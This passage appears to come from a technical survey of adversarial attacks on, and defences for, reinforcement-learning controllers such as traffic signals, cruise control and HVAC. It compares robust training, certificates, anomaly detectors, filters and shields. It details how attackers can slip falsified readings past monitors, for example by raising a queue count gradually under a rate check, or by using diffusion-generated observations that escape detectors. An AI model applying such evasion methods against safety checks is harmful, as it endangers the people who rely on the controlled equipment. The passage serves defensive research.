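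Some of the image changes Korkmaz tested sharply lowered controllers' scores. In Pong, shifting the image by two pixels in one direction and one in the other made an ordinary controller lose by the maximum of 21 points. In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees cut the score to 2, while an attack computed from the policy itself cut it to 15. Korkmaz also found that adversarially trained controllers, including some whose training came with claims of certified robustness, were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of these changes.

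This probably carries over to drones and cars that steer by camera, where a loose mount can rotate the picture and rain can blur it, although a game screen is far simpler than a street. It is much less informative about the voltage controller or a traffic signal, whose inputs are short lists of numbers that cannot be rotated or blurred. Their usual problems are drifting sensors, failed detectors and late commands.

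The evidence on such controllers is mixed. Pinto and colleagues' hardened robots coped better than ordinary ones when their mass or the friction of the floor changed, but a heavier body or a slippery floor acts much like the extra forces those robots had trained against. The drones that had trained against other disturbances did worse than an undefended one when their position was off by a constant amount, the kind of error a badly calibrated sensor produces. Hardening a controller against attacks is therefore likely to help it handle faults that resemble those attacks, but it may make the controller worse at handling other faults, which need to be checked separately.

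## What do robust objectives and certificates guarantee?

Adversarial training shows only that a controller withstood the attacks that were tried. Two other approaches are meant to account for every false reading within the perturbation budget. A *robust objective* is a training goal that rewards good worst-case behaviour or penalises sensitivity to input changes. A *certificate* is a mathematical guarantee about a policy's behaviour under every perturbation within a stated budget. Most robust objectives do not provide a certificate, and the guarantee in a certificate is usually narrower than one might expect.

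### A limit on lost return

In the state-adversarial model, the attacker can lower the return only by changing the policy's actions. In their 2020 paper on that model, Zhang and colleagues prove that

largest loss of return from any state ≤ α·D

D = the largest distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), over every state s and every false state ŝ in B(s)

α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R

R is the size of the largest possible reward. The distance is the *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. If a false reading lowers the probability of one signal phase from 90% to 88% and raises the probability of another by the same amount, the distance is 0.02.

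With γ = 0.99, α is 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.0001) × R, or 19,802·R. But if each reward is between −R and R, the discounted total is between −100·R and 100·R, so no attack can reduce the total by more than 200·R. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below 200/19,802, or about 1%. For the signal in the example, the bound is 396·R, almost twice the largest possible loss.

The threshold is roughly 1 − γ, so it falls from 11% at γ = 0.9 to 0.1% at γ = 0.999. The bound is even less useful for a DQN, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If one false reading in one state can change that action, D is 1 and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

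Its main use has been to justify a training penalty. For a PPO policy that picks actions from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance C, the penalty is

½ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

Training searches for the false reading that shifts the policy's average action the most, relative to the policy's randomness, and penalises the square of that shift. The guarantee no longer holds with this penalty, because the bound depends on the worst case over all states and the penalty covers only those visited in training.

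The penalty still worked well in simulation. The strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary humanoid controller's return from 5,271 to 884, while a controller trained with the penalty earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one. For the one-legged Hopper, the penalty raised the return under attack by less, from 734 to 1,403. The penalty also avoided the instability that can ruin adversarial training. A humanoid controller trained under a simple attack at half its steps earned only 234 even without an attack.

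### Penalising the changes that do harm

The smoothness penalty treats a harmless change of action much like a harmful one. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, separate the two. Their method, RADIAL-RL, minimises

κ·(ordinary training loss) + (1 − κ)·(adversarial loss)

where κ is between 0 and 1. For a DQN, the software first calculates the lowest and highest value that each action's Q could take under any perturbation within the budget. If a is the action taken and y is any other action, the adversarial loss is the average of

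Σ_y gap(y) · overlap(y)

gap(y) = max(0, Q(a) − Q(y))

overlap(y) = max(0, highest Q(y) − lowest Q(a) + ½·gap(y))

The battery controller in the earlier example rates charging by 40% at 3.0, charging by 50% at 2.9 and discharging at 1.0. If false readings could lower the first score to 2.6 and raise the other two to 3.3 and 2.7, the loss would be 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for charging by 50% and 2.0 × 1.1 = 2.2 for discharging. Training therefore focuses mainly on preventing a switch from charging to discharging, which is the reversal that the bifurcation attack exploits.

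For PPO, RADIAL replaces each action's probability in the ordinary loss with the worst case that a false reading could produce. This is the lowest possible probability if the action turned out better than expected, and the highest otherwise.

Some researchers call such methods "certified defenses", but Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the name because the method cannot give certificates for unseen data.

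### Planning for an attack that continues

Both methods evaluate one decision at a time, so they can miss danger that builds up over several decisions. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two routes home, one of which passes a bomb. A policy may be equally insensitive to false readings on both routes, but even a small change of course is fatal beside the bomb.

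Their method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust RL), trains a second critic to estimate the return if the attack never stops. Its estimate W moves towards

W(s, a) ← r + γ · min over â in A(s′) of W(s′, â)

where A(s′) contains every action that an attacker could induce in the next state. Suppose the reward is 1, the policy's preferred next action is worth 10, and an attacker could induce one worth 4. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 3.96 = 4.96 instead of 10.9. The policy then minimises

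L = L_ordinary + κ₁·L_worst + κ₂·L_smooth

L_worst = −average of Σₐ π(a|s)·W(s, a)

L_smooth = average of w(s) · max over ŝ in B(s) of distance(π(s), π(ŝ))

The weight w(s) is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in that state, so training reduces sensitivity most where a wrong action would lower the expected return most.

In theory, repeating the update for W converges to the exact worst-case return, or to a lower value if the software includes actions that an attacker cannot induce. In practice, a neural network learns W from samples, so the learned value is an estimate and does not guarantee a minimum return.

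Liang and colleagues compared the methods on Atari games. These are the average scores in BankHeist, with a budget of 3/255 per pixel:

| Controller | No attack | PGD | PA-AD (learned adversary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 102 |
| Smoothness penalty | 1,245 | 1,176 | 489 |
| RADIAL | 1,178 | 1,176 | 508 |
| WocaR | 1,220 | 1,214 | 754 |

The learned adversary reduced scores by more than half under the smoothness penalty and RADIAL, and by more than a third under WocaR, although all three defences appear almost complete when tested only with PGD. Training took 18 hours for WocaR, 17 for RADIAL and 35 for the smoothness penalty.

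*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, from September 2026, removes the second critic. Its method, Advis, estimates the return under attack by reweighting runs already recorded in ordinary training:

weight of a run = the product, over its steps, of π_worst(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

estimated return under attack = the average of weight × return

π_worst is RADIAL's worst-case policy, and π_old is the policy that produced the run. Suppose two recorded runs earned returns of 100 and 20. If an attack would multiply the probability of the first run by 0.5 and that of the second by 1.5, the estimated return under attack is (0.5 × 100 + 1.5 × 20)/2 = 40, compared with an ordinary average of 60. Training can either raise this estimate directly or reduce the gap between it and the ordinary return.

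The weights are sensitive to small changes because they multiply across steps. If each action in a 200-step run is 5% less likely under attack, the run's weight falls to about 0.00004, so the run hardly counts. Advis therefore uses short stretches of a run, which limits its time horizon. In tests on simulated robots, with 2,328 learned attackers per controller, Advis had better worst-case performance than the earlier methods.

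### Disturbed commands and outside forces

None of these objectives protects a command on its way to the equipment. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, deal with that case by solving

maximise over π [ minimise over δ the return when the equipment receives a + δ ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε at every step

As in WocaR, a second critic learns the worst case without a trained attacker:

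Q_adv(s, a) ← r + γ · min over δ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)

The policy maximises ω·Q(s, a) + (1 − ω)·Q_adv(s, a + δ\*), where δ\* is the most harmful change to the action and ω sets the importance of nominal performance. Nie and colleagues also describe two earlier formulations. In one, the adversary has a fixed probability of replacing the controller's whole action, and in the other it blends its own action into the controller's.

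The exact version of the procedure provably reaches the best policy for this robust objective, but neural networks only approximate that procedure. The perturbation budget, ε, matters more in practice. A small ε is a reasonable model of a sticking valve or a slightly miscalibrated motor, but an intruder who can write to the actuator has no reason to stay within that limit.

Other attacks, and ordinary wind or friction, push on the equipment itself. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, keep a training adversary from pushing too hard by dividing the damage by the effort:

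J = E[ Σₖ γᵏ·cₖ ] / E[ Σₖ γᵏ·‖wₖ‖² ]

Here cₖ is the controller's cost at step k and wₖ is the disturbance. The controller tries to lower J and the adversary tries to raise it. Doubling every disturbance quadruples the denominator, so it raises J only if the total cost more than quadruples.

The ratio resembles the one in H-infinity control, but H-infinity control uses the worst ratio over all disturbances, while J uses only the single adversary that training produced. Lee and Lee state that J gives no formal guarantee. On a simulated double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost at every force tested, including one stronger than any in training. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum.

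### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A certificate has to come from a calculation that covers the whole budget. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one that works on an already trained DQN. The method, CARRL, assumes that the true state is somewhere within the budget around the reported one, and picks the action whose lowest possible value is highest:

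a = the action that maximises [ min over s in B(ŝ) of Q(s, a) ]

Suppose a controller has one reading, which an attacker can shift by 0.1. "Sensitivity" is the most that an action's value can change per unit of the reading:

| Action | Q at the reported reading | Sensitivity | Lowest possible Q | Highest possible Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

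An ordinary DQN takes A, while CARRL takes B. The extended version, by Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds a certificate for that choice. The loss, compared with the best action for the true state, is at most

(highest possible Q of any action) − (lowest possible Q of the chosen action) = 1.20 − 0.85 = 0.35

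The budget can differ for each input, which helps to model realizable attacks. For the Cologne attacker, the budget could be large for two queue counts and zero for the other fourteen readings.

The certificate holds only if Q is correct, but a trained network only estimates Q. Q also assumes that readings are not falsified from the next step on, so the 0.35 covers one false report, not a continuing attack. Liang and colleagues point out that an action that seems safe now can lead to a state where the next attack does far more harm.

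CARRL's certificate also does not cover every improvement in its test results. When Lütjens and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to the readings of a pole-balancing controller, its score fell from 199 to 141. CARRL with a budget of 0.05 raised the score to 180, but many of the errors were larger than that budget, so the certificate did not apply and the gain is only an experimental result.

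*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, from November 2026, studies a version of this rule with memory. The controller keeps the set of possible true states that fit everything it has received and done so far, and considers the worst case only within that set. For example, if a level sensor can be wrong by up to 1 cm and reports 10 cm, the true level is between 9 and 11 cm. The controller then adds exactly 2 cm, which raises the range to between 11 and 13 cm. If the next report is 11 cm, the level must also be between 10 and 12 cm, so the controller considers only levels between 11 and 12 cm.

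The study compared using worst-case values in training with using them only to choose actions in operation. On two small navigation tasks and a pole-balancing task, most of the robustness came from choosing actions by their worst-case values in operation. A controller that trained under attack but then simply took its top-rated action did about as well as an undefended one.

The protection therefore requires extra computation at every decision. For the pole, the software tested two values for each of four readings, or 16 combinations. With the sixteen readings in Cologne, it would have to test 65,536. The approach also needs to know the budget and, in the pole experiment, exactly how the equipment moves. In one of the navigation tasks, the rule was too cautious when nobody was attacking, because the set rarely shrank to a single state.

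### Certificates from added noise

Another way to limit an attacker's influence is to blur the controller's input on purpose. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, average each action's Q over many noisy copies of the observation, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. One small change to the observation can then move the average only a little. If the two best actions have averages Q₁ and Q₂, and Q always lies between V_min and V_max, the controller's choice cannot change while the total perturbation stays below

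radius = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹((Q₁ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)) − Φ⁻¹((Q₂ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)) ]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, averages of 0.8 and 0.6, and a range from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.05 × (0.842 − 0.253) = 0.029. The radius limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attacker could stay within it by altering one reading by 0.029 or sixteen readings by 0.007 each.

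More noise makes the averages smoother but also brings them closer together, so each task has a best amount of noise. The certificate applies to the averaged policy, not the original network. It holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence, because the software estimates the averages from samples and must also estimate V_min and V_max. Most importantly, it guarantees only that the action stays the same, even if that action is a bad one.

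CROP can also give a lower limit on the return of a whole run, by adding noise at every step and treating the run as one long input. Average return, however, can hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on risk-sensitive control, certify a different quantity:

U = (1/β) · log E[ exp(β · total reward) ], with β < 0

A more negative β gives bad outcomes more weight. If a run earns either 10 or 0 with equal probability, the average is 5, but U is 3.8 for β = −0.1 and 0.7 for β = −1.

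To find a lower limit on U, Li and colleagues replace the set of possible perturbations with a larger set of probability distributions that is easier to search. This limit is valid but may be lower than necessary. They found that training with some risk aversion usually raised the certified limit, especially for large budgets, but too much made the policy so cautious that the limit fell.

### A certified heating and cooling controller

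A building's owner probably cares more about whether the rooms stay comfortable than about a certified return. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, tried to prove that a PPO controller keeps eight simulated zones in Morocco between 20 and 26 °C. If every ten-minute step that starts inside that band also ends inside it, the temperatures will stay there however long the controller runs.

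The proof starts from recorded simulator steps. A new situation that closely resembles a recorded one should lead to similar temperatures, differing by at most

r = Σ (sensitivity of the next temperatures × distance to the nearest recorded situation)

The terms are 0.372 °C for the current temperatures, 0.277 °C for other conditions such as weather and occupancy, 0.332 °C for the policy's response and 0.016 °C for disturbances. They add up to 0.997 °C. If every recorded step ended at least that far inside the band, every similar step will also end inside the band.

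The reported safety margin of 2.003 °C is half the width of the band (3 °C) minus 0.997 °C. It does not measure the sensor error that the controller can tolerate or the distance that the rooms keep from the limits.

The proof also has gaps. The software calculated the policy's sensitivity from its weights, but took the building's sensitivities from the largest responses in the simulated data, and the true values could be larger. It measured coverage by the largest distance between any recorded situation and its nearest recorded neighbour, which can miss large holes in the data. For example, if the recorded temperatures are 21.0, 21.1, 24.0 and 24.1 °C, every record has a neighbour within 0.1 °C, but 22.5 °C is at least 1.4 °C from all of them. Finally, the theorem requires the recorded temperatures to stay between 20.997 and 25.003 °C, but Ziadi and colleagues report only that the temperatures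 stayed between 20 and 26 °C.

Ziadi and colleagues also retrained the controller before certifying it, putting almost all the weight on comfort. The study's main comfort result comes from the earlier version, which left the comfort band at 15.4% of time steps.

They did not model falsified sensors. By the same inequality, a sensor error of size e would add about 112·e to r, because the error is multiplied by the policy's sensitivity to its inputs (8.3) and the temperatures' sensitivity to commands (13.5). An error of 0.018 in the policy's input units would eliminate the margin. If those inputs are scaled so that 0 to 1 covers 30 degrees, this error is about half a degree on one thermometer.

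### What each guarantee covers

| Guarantee | What it limits | Period | Budget | What it assumes about the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound of Zhang and colleagues | Loss of return | Whole run | Any set B(s), at every step | The largest possible reward |
| CARRL | Loss from choosing the wrong action | One decision | Separate limit for each input | The trained Q is correct |
| CROP, action | Change of action | One decision | Total change to one observation | The range of Q |
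| CROP, return | Fall in return | Run of fixed length | The same limit at every step | Sampled runs represent the plant |
| Li and colleagues | Fall in risk-adjusted return | Run of fixed length | One total for the whole run | Sampled runs represent the plant |
| Ziadi and colleagues | Room temperature | Indefinite | No false readings | Sensitivities and coverage estimated in a simulator |

Two certificates with the same ε may therefore describe very different attackers. If an attacker spreads a whole-run budget of 0.2 evenly over 100 decisions, each decision gets only 0.02, because the squares of the perturbations must sum to no more than the square of the budget. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 at every decision can make each perturbation ten times as large.

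### Why the bounds loosen

A guarantee for a long run has to allow for an attack at every step. In CROP's simplest limit on the return, the possible loss, as a share of the range of returns, is

0.8 · (ε/σ) · √H

where H is the number of decisions. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the attacker could take 8% of the range in one decision, 40% in 25 and 80% in 100. For an hour at the Cologne junction, or 360 decisions, the formula gives 152%, which guarantees nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is loose and offer tighter alternatives. One of them searches through the action changes that an attacker could cause, but if two actions were possible at each of 30 decisions, there could be over a billion sequences.

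Larger networks are also harder to certify. Finding the exact range of a network's output is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every network. Faster methods pass ranges from layer to layer but ignore how the values within a layer are related. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2. Later layers start from that inflated range, so the error can grow with depth.

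A missing certificate therefore does not show that a controller is weak. Zhang and colleagues trained one Pong controller with a smoothness penalty, and it won by the maximum 21 points under PGD attack even though their software could not certify any of its decisions. Training a network with the same bounds later used to certify it can make those bounds tighter, but it may produce a network that fits the bounds better than the task.

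### Reports outside the budget

A certificate does not cover perturbations larger than its budget. The radius of 0.029 in the CROP example would be about one vehicle on the Cologne junction's scale of 40. The attacker at that junction added twenty fake vehicles to each of two lanes, so a controller could have a valid certificate for every decision and still give a green light to an empty road.

An engineer could instead give CARRL a budget of 20 vehicles for those two lanes. The certificate would then cover the attack, but when the reported queue is 25, the true queue might be anywhere from 5 to 45. The controller would have to choose a phase that is acceptable across that range, and would probably serve real queues worse.

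Robust training can make controllers less robust to changes outside the perturbation budget. In tests by Korkmaz, Atari controllers trained with RADIAL or the smoothness penalty performed worse than ordinary ones when the images were changed. Images altered by diffusion models also exceed the budget and are a further threat to such controllers.

The controller with memory can fail when a fabricated report lies too far from every state the controller considers possible. The software then falls back on the action that looks best for the reported reading, even though the mismatch is a reason to reject that reading. This never happened in the study's logged runs, because every attack had to stay within the budget, but an attacker who ignored the budget could cause this failure.

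## Can false readings be caught, or bad actions overridden, in time?

Adversarial training and robust objectives change the policy, whereas other defences add software around it. Some of this software checks or alters readings before the policy receives them, and some checks the policy's actions before they reach the equipment. An operator can add such software to a supplier's controller without retraining the policy.

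### A limit on how fast a queue can grow

The simplest checks use a physical limit. One lane can pass about 1,800 vehicles an hour (its saturation flow), or one every two seconds, so its queue can grow by at most about 5 vehicles in the ten seconds between the Cologne controller's decisions. Software could therefore reject any report of a larger increase.

Suppose four vehicles are waiting, no others arrive, and an attacker wants the controller to receive a queue of 24:

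| Time | Real queue | Sudden false report | Gradual false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 s | 4 | 24, rejected | 9, accepted |
| 20 s | 4 | 24, rejected | 14, accepted |
| 30 s | 4 | 24, rejected | 19, accepted |
| 40 s | 4 | 24, rejected | 24, accepted |

The check stops the sudden report, but the gradual one gets all twenty false vehicles past it in four intervals. Real arrivals slow the attacker down because they use up part of the permitted growth of five vehicles per interval. If two real vehicles arrive in every interval, the attacker can add only three false ones each time and needs seven intervals to reach twenty. A green light speeds the attacker up. If the real queue shrinks by three vehicles while the reported one grows by five, the attacker has added eight false vehicles in one interval.

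What the software does with a rejected report also matters. If it trims the report to the largest permitted value, it turns the sudden attack into the gradual one. If it keeps the last accepted value instead, it could indefinitely reject correct readings from a detector that has recovered from a fault.

A test that adds up small deviations can catch slow growth. The usual one is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which keeps a running score S:

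S(new) = max(0, S(old) + growth − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

With k = 3 and h = 6, the gradual attack produces scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the alarm comes at 40 seconds, just as the attacker reaches the target. A lower threshold would give an earlier alarm, but a crowd leaving a stadium can also make a queue grow by 5 vehicles at a time. To tell an attack from real traffic, the software needs a second source, such as a detector buried at the stop line. If the reported queue is 24 vehicles and only four cross the line during a long green, most of the queue was false. An attacker who controls only the radio reports can't change that count, but the software can detect the mismatch only after the controller has wasted the green.

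### Comparing readings with a prediction

Many processes have no limit as simple as saturation flow, so engineers compare each reading with the value that a model of the equipment predicts from earlier readings and commands. The difference is called the *residual*, and a large one raises an alarm.

In the earlier example of a quantity that grows by a tenth at every step, a constant sensor bias b produces a residual of b when it begins. At every later step the residual is only 0.1b, because the prediction is based on the previous reading, which is also false. The bias is therefore most likely to trigger the alarm at the start, and an attacker can avoid that initial large residual by introducing the bias gradually.

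Boddupalli, Rao and Ray (2021), in *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, applied a similar idea to a cruise-control formula that uses the acceleration the car ahead reports by radio. Their system, RACCON, uses a neural network trained on normal driving to predict the formula's command, and raises an alarm if the actual command differs by more than a threshold. These are the results for a simulated motorway on a windy day:

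| Threshold | Normal messages wrongly flagged | Smallest continuous false acceleration caught (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 3.0% | 0.30 |
| 0.18 | 10.7% | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 11.9% | 0.01 |
| 0.13 | 21.2% | 0 |
| 0.12 | 58.1% | 0 |

Boddupalli and colleagues chose 0.15 because a continuous error above 0.04 noticeably affected safety or efficiency. In the last two rows, "catching" an error of zero means that the alarm goes off without an attack. False alarms that happened to fall during an attack may also explain part of the sudden improvement from 0.30 to 0.01.

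RACCON can tolerate so many false alarms because its response is mild. It discards the radioed acceleration and estimates a new one from the car's own radar:

acceleration ≈ (speed of the car ahead now − its speed at the last reading) / time between readings

It then checks that the gap would remain safe even if the car ahead stopped suddenly. In a range of simulated attacks, this kept the cars between 0.55 and 0.75 seconds apart. Boddupalli and colleagues compared it with switching to ordinary cruise control, which doesn't use radio messages and aims for a gap of 1.2 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a 1.2-second gap is 36 metres, while a 0.55-second gap is 16.5 metres. The switch also prevented collisions, but the gap was above 0.75 seconds 44 to 49% of the time. Both responses rely on correct readings from the car's own sensors.

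False alarms are a bigger problem when a person has to respond. The Cologne controller makes 8,640 decisions a day, so a check that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 86 false alarms, and operators would soon ignore it. Requiring three flags in a row would delay each alarm by 20 seconds and, if the errors were independent, reduce false alarms to about three a year. But real errors are rarely independent, because a broken detector tends to keep causing them.

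### Filtering every reading

A filter alters every reading to try to remove whatever the attacker added, so it does not have to decide whether an attack is happening. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026) benchmarks such filters. It tests DQN, PPO and SAC controllers trained on two simulators, one of a lunar lander and one of motorway driving. These six controllers, four attack settings and eight defence settings make 192 combinations. The attack settings are no attack, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the few most influential inputs. Each combination ran for 600 episodes, with budgets from 0 to 0.05.

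The main filters were:

- *smoothing*, which averages the last three observations
- *median smoothing*, which takes the middle value of the last five
- *noise*, which adds a small random amount
- *rounding*, which moves each reading to one of 16 levels
- *outlier clipping*, which pulls in readings that are far from recent ones
- a *detector*, which replaces suspicious readings with the last one it judged clean

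The other two settings were no defence and clipping to a fixed range, for which the paper lists no scores. Each score below is the average return across the budgets, divided by the return with neither attack nor defence. A score of 1 therefore means no harm, and a negative score means the average return was negative.

| Controller | Attack | No defence | Smoothing | Median | Noise | Rounding | Clipping | Detector |
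|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN | FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| Lander, DQN | PGD | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.43 | −0.47 | −2.02 |
| Lander, DQN | JSMA | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.43 | −0.50 | −2.03 |
| Lander, SAC | FGSM | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.39 | −0.86 | −0.63 |
| Lander, SAC | PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
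| Lander, SAC | JSMA | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.29 | −0.85 | −0.74 |
| Highway, DQN | FGSM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Highway, DQN | PGD | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Highway, DQN | JSMA | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Highway, SAC | FGSM | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Highway, SAC | PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
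| Highway, SAC | JSMA | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The table leaves out PPO. On the lander, PPO was barely better than a random controller, so its scores there mean little. On the highway, it scored exactly 1.000 every time, which suggests that it does much the same thing whatever readings it receives.

Smoothing helped most where the attack did the most damage. It raised the SAC lander's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, recovering about two fifths of the loss. But the attacks did not harm the SAC highway controller, and smoothing roughly halved its score, to about 0.54. With clipping the score was about 0.3, and with the detector about 0.16. According to the paper's abstract, smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance", which is hard to reconcile with the highway result.

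A camera image contains thousands of pixels that largely repeat the same information, so a filter can blur many of them without hiding an obstacle. The lander has only eight inputs and the highway controller 25, and if a filter distorts a car's speed, the other inputs may not make up for it. Each filter distorts in its own way:

- Smoothing delays the readings. If the height falls from 5 to 4 to 3, the average is 4, so the controller acts on the height one step earlier.
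- Rounding can add more error than the attack. Sixteen levels between −1 and 1 are 0.133 apart, so a reading can move by up to 0.067, compared with 0.05 for the largest attack.
- Clipping hides sudden changes, which are often the ones that matter. The benchmark's limit is four times the median distance of recent readings from their own median. If the distance to the next car reads 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, that limit is 0.04. When the car ahead brakes and the distance drops to 0.40, the controller receives 0.46.

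The detector can do even more harm, because the controller may keep receiving an old reading while the equipment's state changes. The DQN highway controller was largely unaffected, perhaps because it chooses among a few fixed actions and a small distortion rarely changes its choice.

Mohan and colleagues added the filters to controllers that were already trained. Training with the filter might avoid much of the loss, since a controller could learn to allow for a delay. But they calculated the attacks on the policy without its filter, so even the better scores may overstate the protection.

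Combining filters may work better than using one. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) averaged three filtered versions of each observation: one with added noise, one from an autoencoder, and one that kept only the main patterns of normal data, much like the projection used against backdoors. The FGSM attack cut a DQN highway controller's reward from 30.6 to 5.9. Each filter alone raised it only to about 7, but averaging them raised it to 18.4 and reduced the collision rate from 50% to 9%. In a merging task, the collision rate fell from 69% to 2%.

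These gains are large, but FGSM was the only attack tested. In the 2026 benchmark, FGSM barely affected a DQN controller in the same simulator, so FGSM's effect must depend heavily on how the controller was trained or on the size of the attack.

### Rebuilding the true state

Another approach is to set suspicious readings aside and estimate the true state from recent history. A scheme from October 2026 for adaptive cruise control, described by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, begins with a check on whether the readings fit sensible driving. It uses a standard formula F for the acceleration of a car that follows another. A sensible driver accelerates more when the gap is wider or the car ahead is pulling away, and less when already going fast:

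∂F/∂(gap) > 0, ∂F/∂(speed of car ahead − own speed) > 0, ∂F/∂(own speed) < 0

The software calculates these three sensitivities from each set of readings and starts the recovery when any sensitivity leaves the range found in attack-free driving. A neural network then estimates the true gap and speeds from the last eight sets of readings, and a policy trained to imitate normal driving chooses the next speed.

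In a simulation of six cars on a ring road, the trigger worked in all ten test drives for each of six attacks. It took less than a tenth of a second for five of the attacks. The sixth froze the speed reading at its current value, and the trigger took 8.7 seconds on average because the frozen reading is close to the true speed at first. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers more than 200 metres in that time, although this attack was one of the least disruptive. During recovery, the gap differed by an average of 0.2 to 0.4 metres from its value in an attack-free drive.

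Some of the attacks were crude, such as large random errors that changed ten times a second. Yang and colleagues tested the trigger only on attacked drives, so they did not measure false alarms. The permitted ranges came from steady simulated driving, so an emergency stop might fall outside them. The recovery also uses the speed of the car ahead to update the gap, so it needs a trustworthy source for that speed.

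For more complex observations, some researchers use a diffusion model to generate the most plausible current observation from the recent history, and the policy acts on the result. One such defence, DMBP, works well against small perturbations. A PPO controller for highway driving earned a reward of 23.3 without an attack, 2.7 under the MAD attack, and 16.8 under MAD with DMBP.

A stronger attack from November 2025 uses diffusion models against these defences. SHIFT, which *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* introduces, generates a realistic false observation with a different meaning, such as a street without its pedestrian. Such a picture has no obvious noise for the defence to remove. The attack has two versions:

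| Task, with the DMBP defence | No attack | Ordinary attack | SHIFT, based on the true history | SHIFT, based on a fictional history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 22.5 | 16.8 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 20.8 | −12.3 | −20.0 |

In another video game, CUSUM and a second test for unusual changes between successive frames missed both versions. A detector for generated images flagged over 95% of ordinary diffusion images but only 3 to 5% of SHIFT's.

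Few real intruders could do this, because the attacker needs to know the policy, its defences and the true state at every step, and must replace each picture in about a fifth of a second. The fictional version also fails if the controller receives even one true observation in time. An independent sensor such as radar might provide one, but a reconstruction based only on history can't, because the history may be false too. A patient attacker used the same weakness to push a drone's position estimate off course.

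### Overriding the action

A *shield* is a separate component that overrides the policy's unsafe actions. In an early design for learned controllers, Xiong and colleagues (2020) attacked a simulated F-16 and several robots by shifting their states. They trained a danger detector on the states before and after successful attacks. They also trained an auxiliary policy, rewarded for returning to states that the detector classified as safe. The original policy stayed in control unless the detector raised an alarm.

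The shield prevented 82.6 to 100% of the safety violations, depending on the controller, and changed the average return by about 6%. In a harder test, Xiong and colleagues searched for new attacks against the shielded controller. This search found 97% fewer unsafe states than before for the F-16, but only 23% fewer for the humanoid robot, although the shield had stopped 92% of the original attacks on the robot. The design gives no guarantee, because the detector learned only from attacks that an earlier search had found. In some states no action can help, for instance when a robot is already falling.

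The shield therefore has to act early. A car at 30 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, and every second of delay in detecting the danger adds 30 metres.

Those attacks moved the equipment but left the readings accurate. If an attacker falsifies the readings, a shield that relies on them may classify a dangerous state as safe. Some limits avoid this problem because they need no readings, such as a fixed range for a valve or a rule that every approach to a junction gets a green light at least once every two minutes. With that rule, no false report can keep an approach on red for longer than two minutes, although an attacker could still waste green time and lengthen the average wait.

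Checks on readings limit how quickly a false value can change and how far it can differ from other evidence. Limits on actions cap some of the harm even if the false reading goes undetected. Neither stops an attacker who stays within the limits and sends plausible false readings for months, as someone might with a house battery.

### When the equipment cannot simply stop

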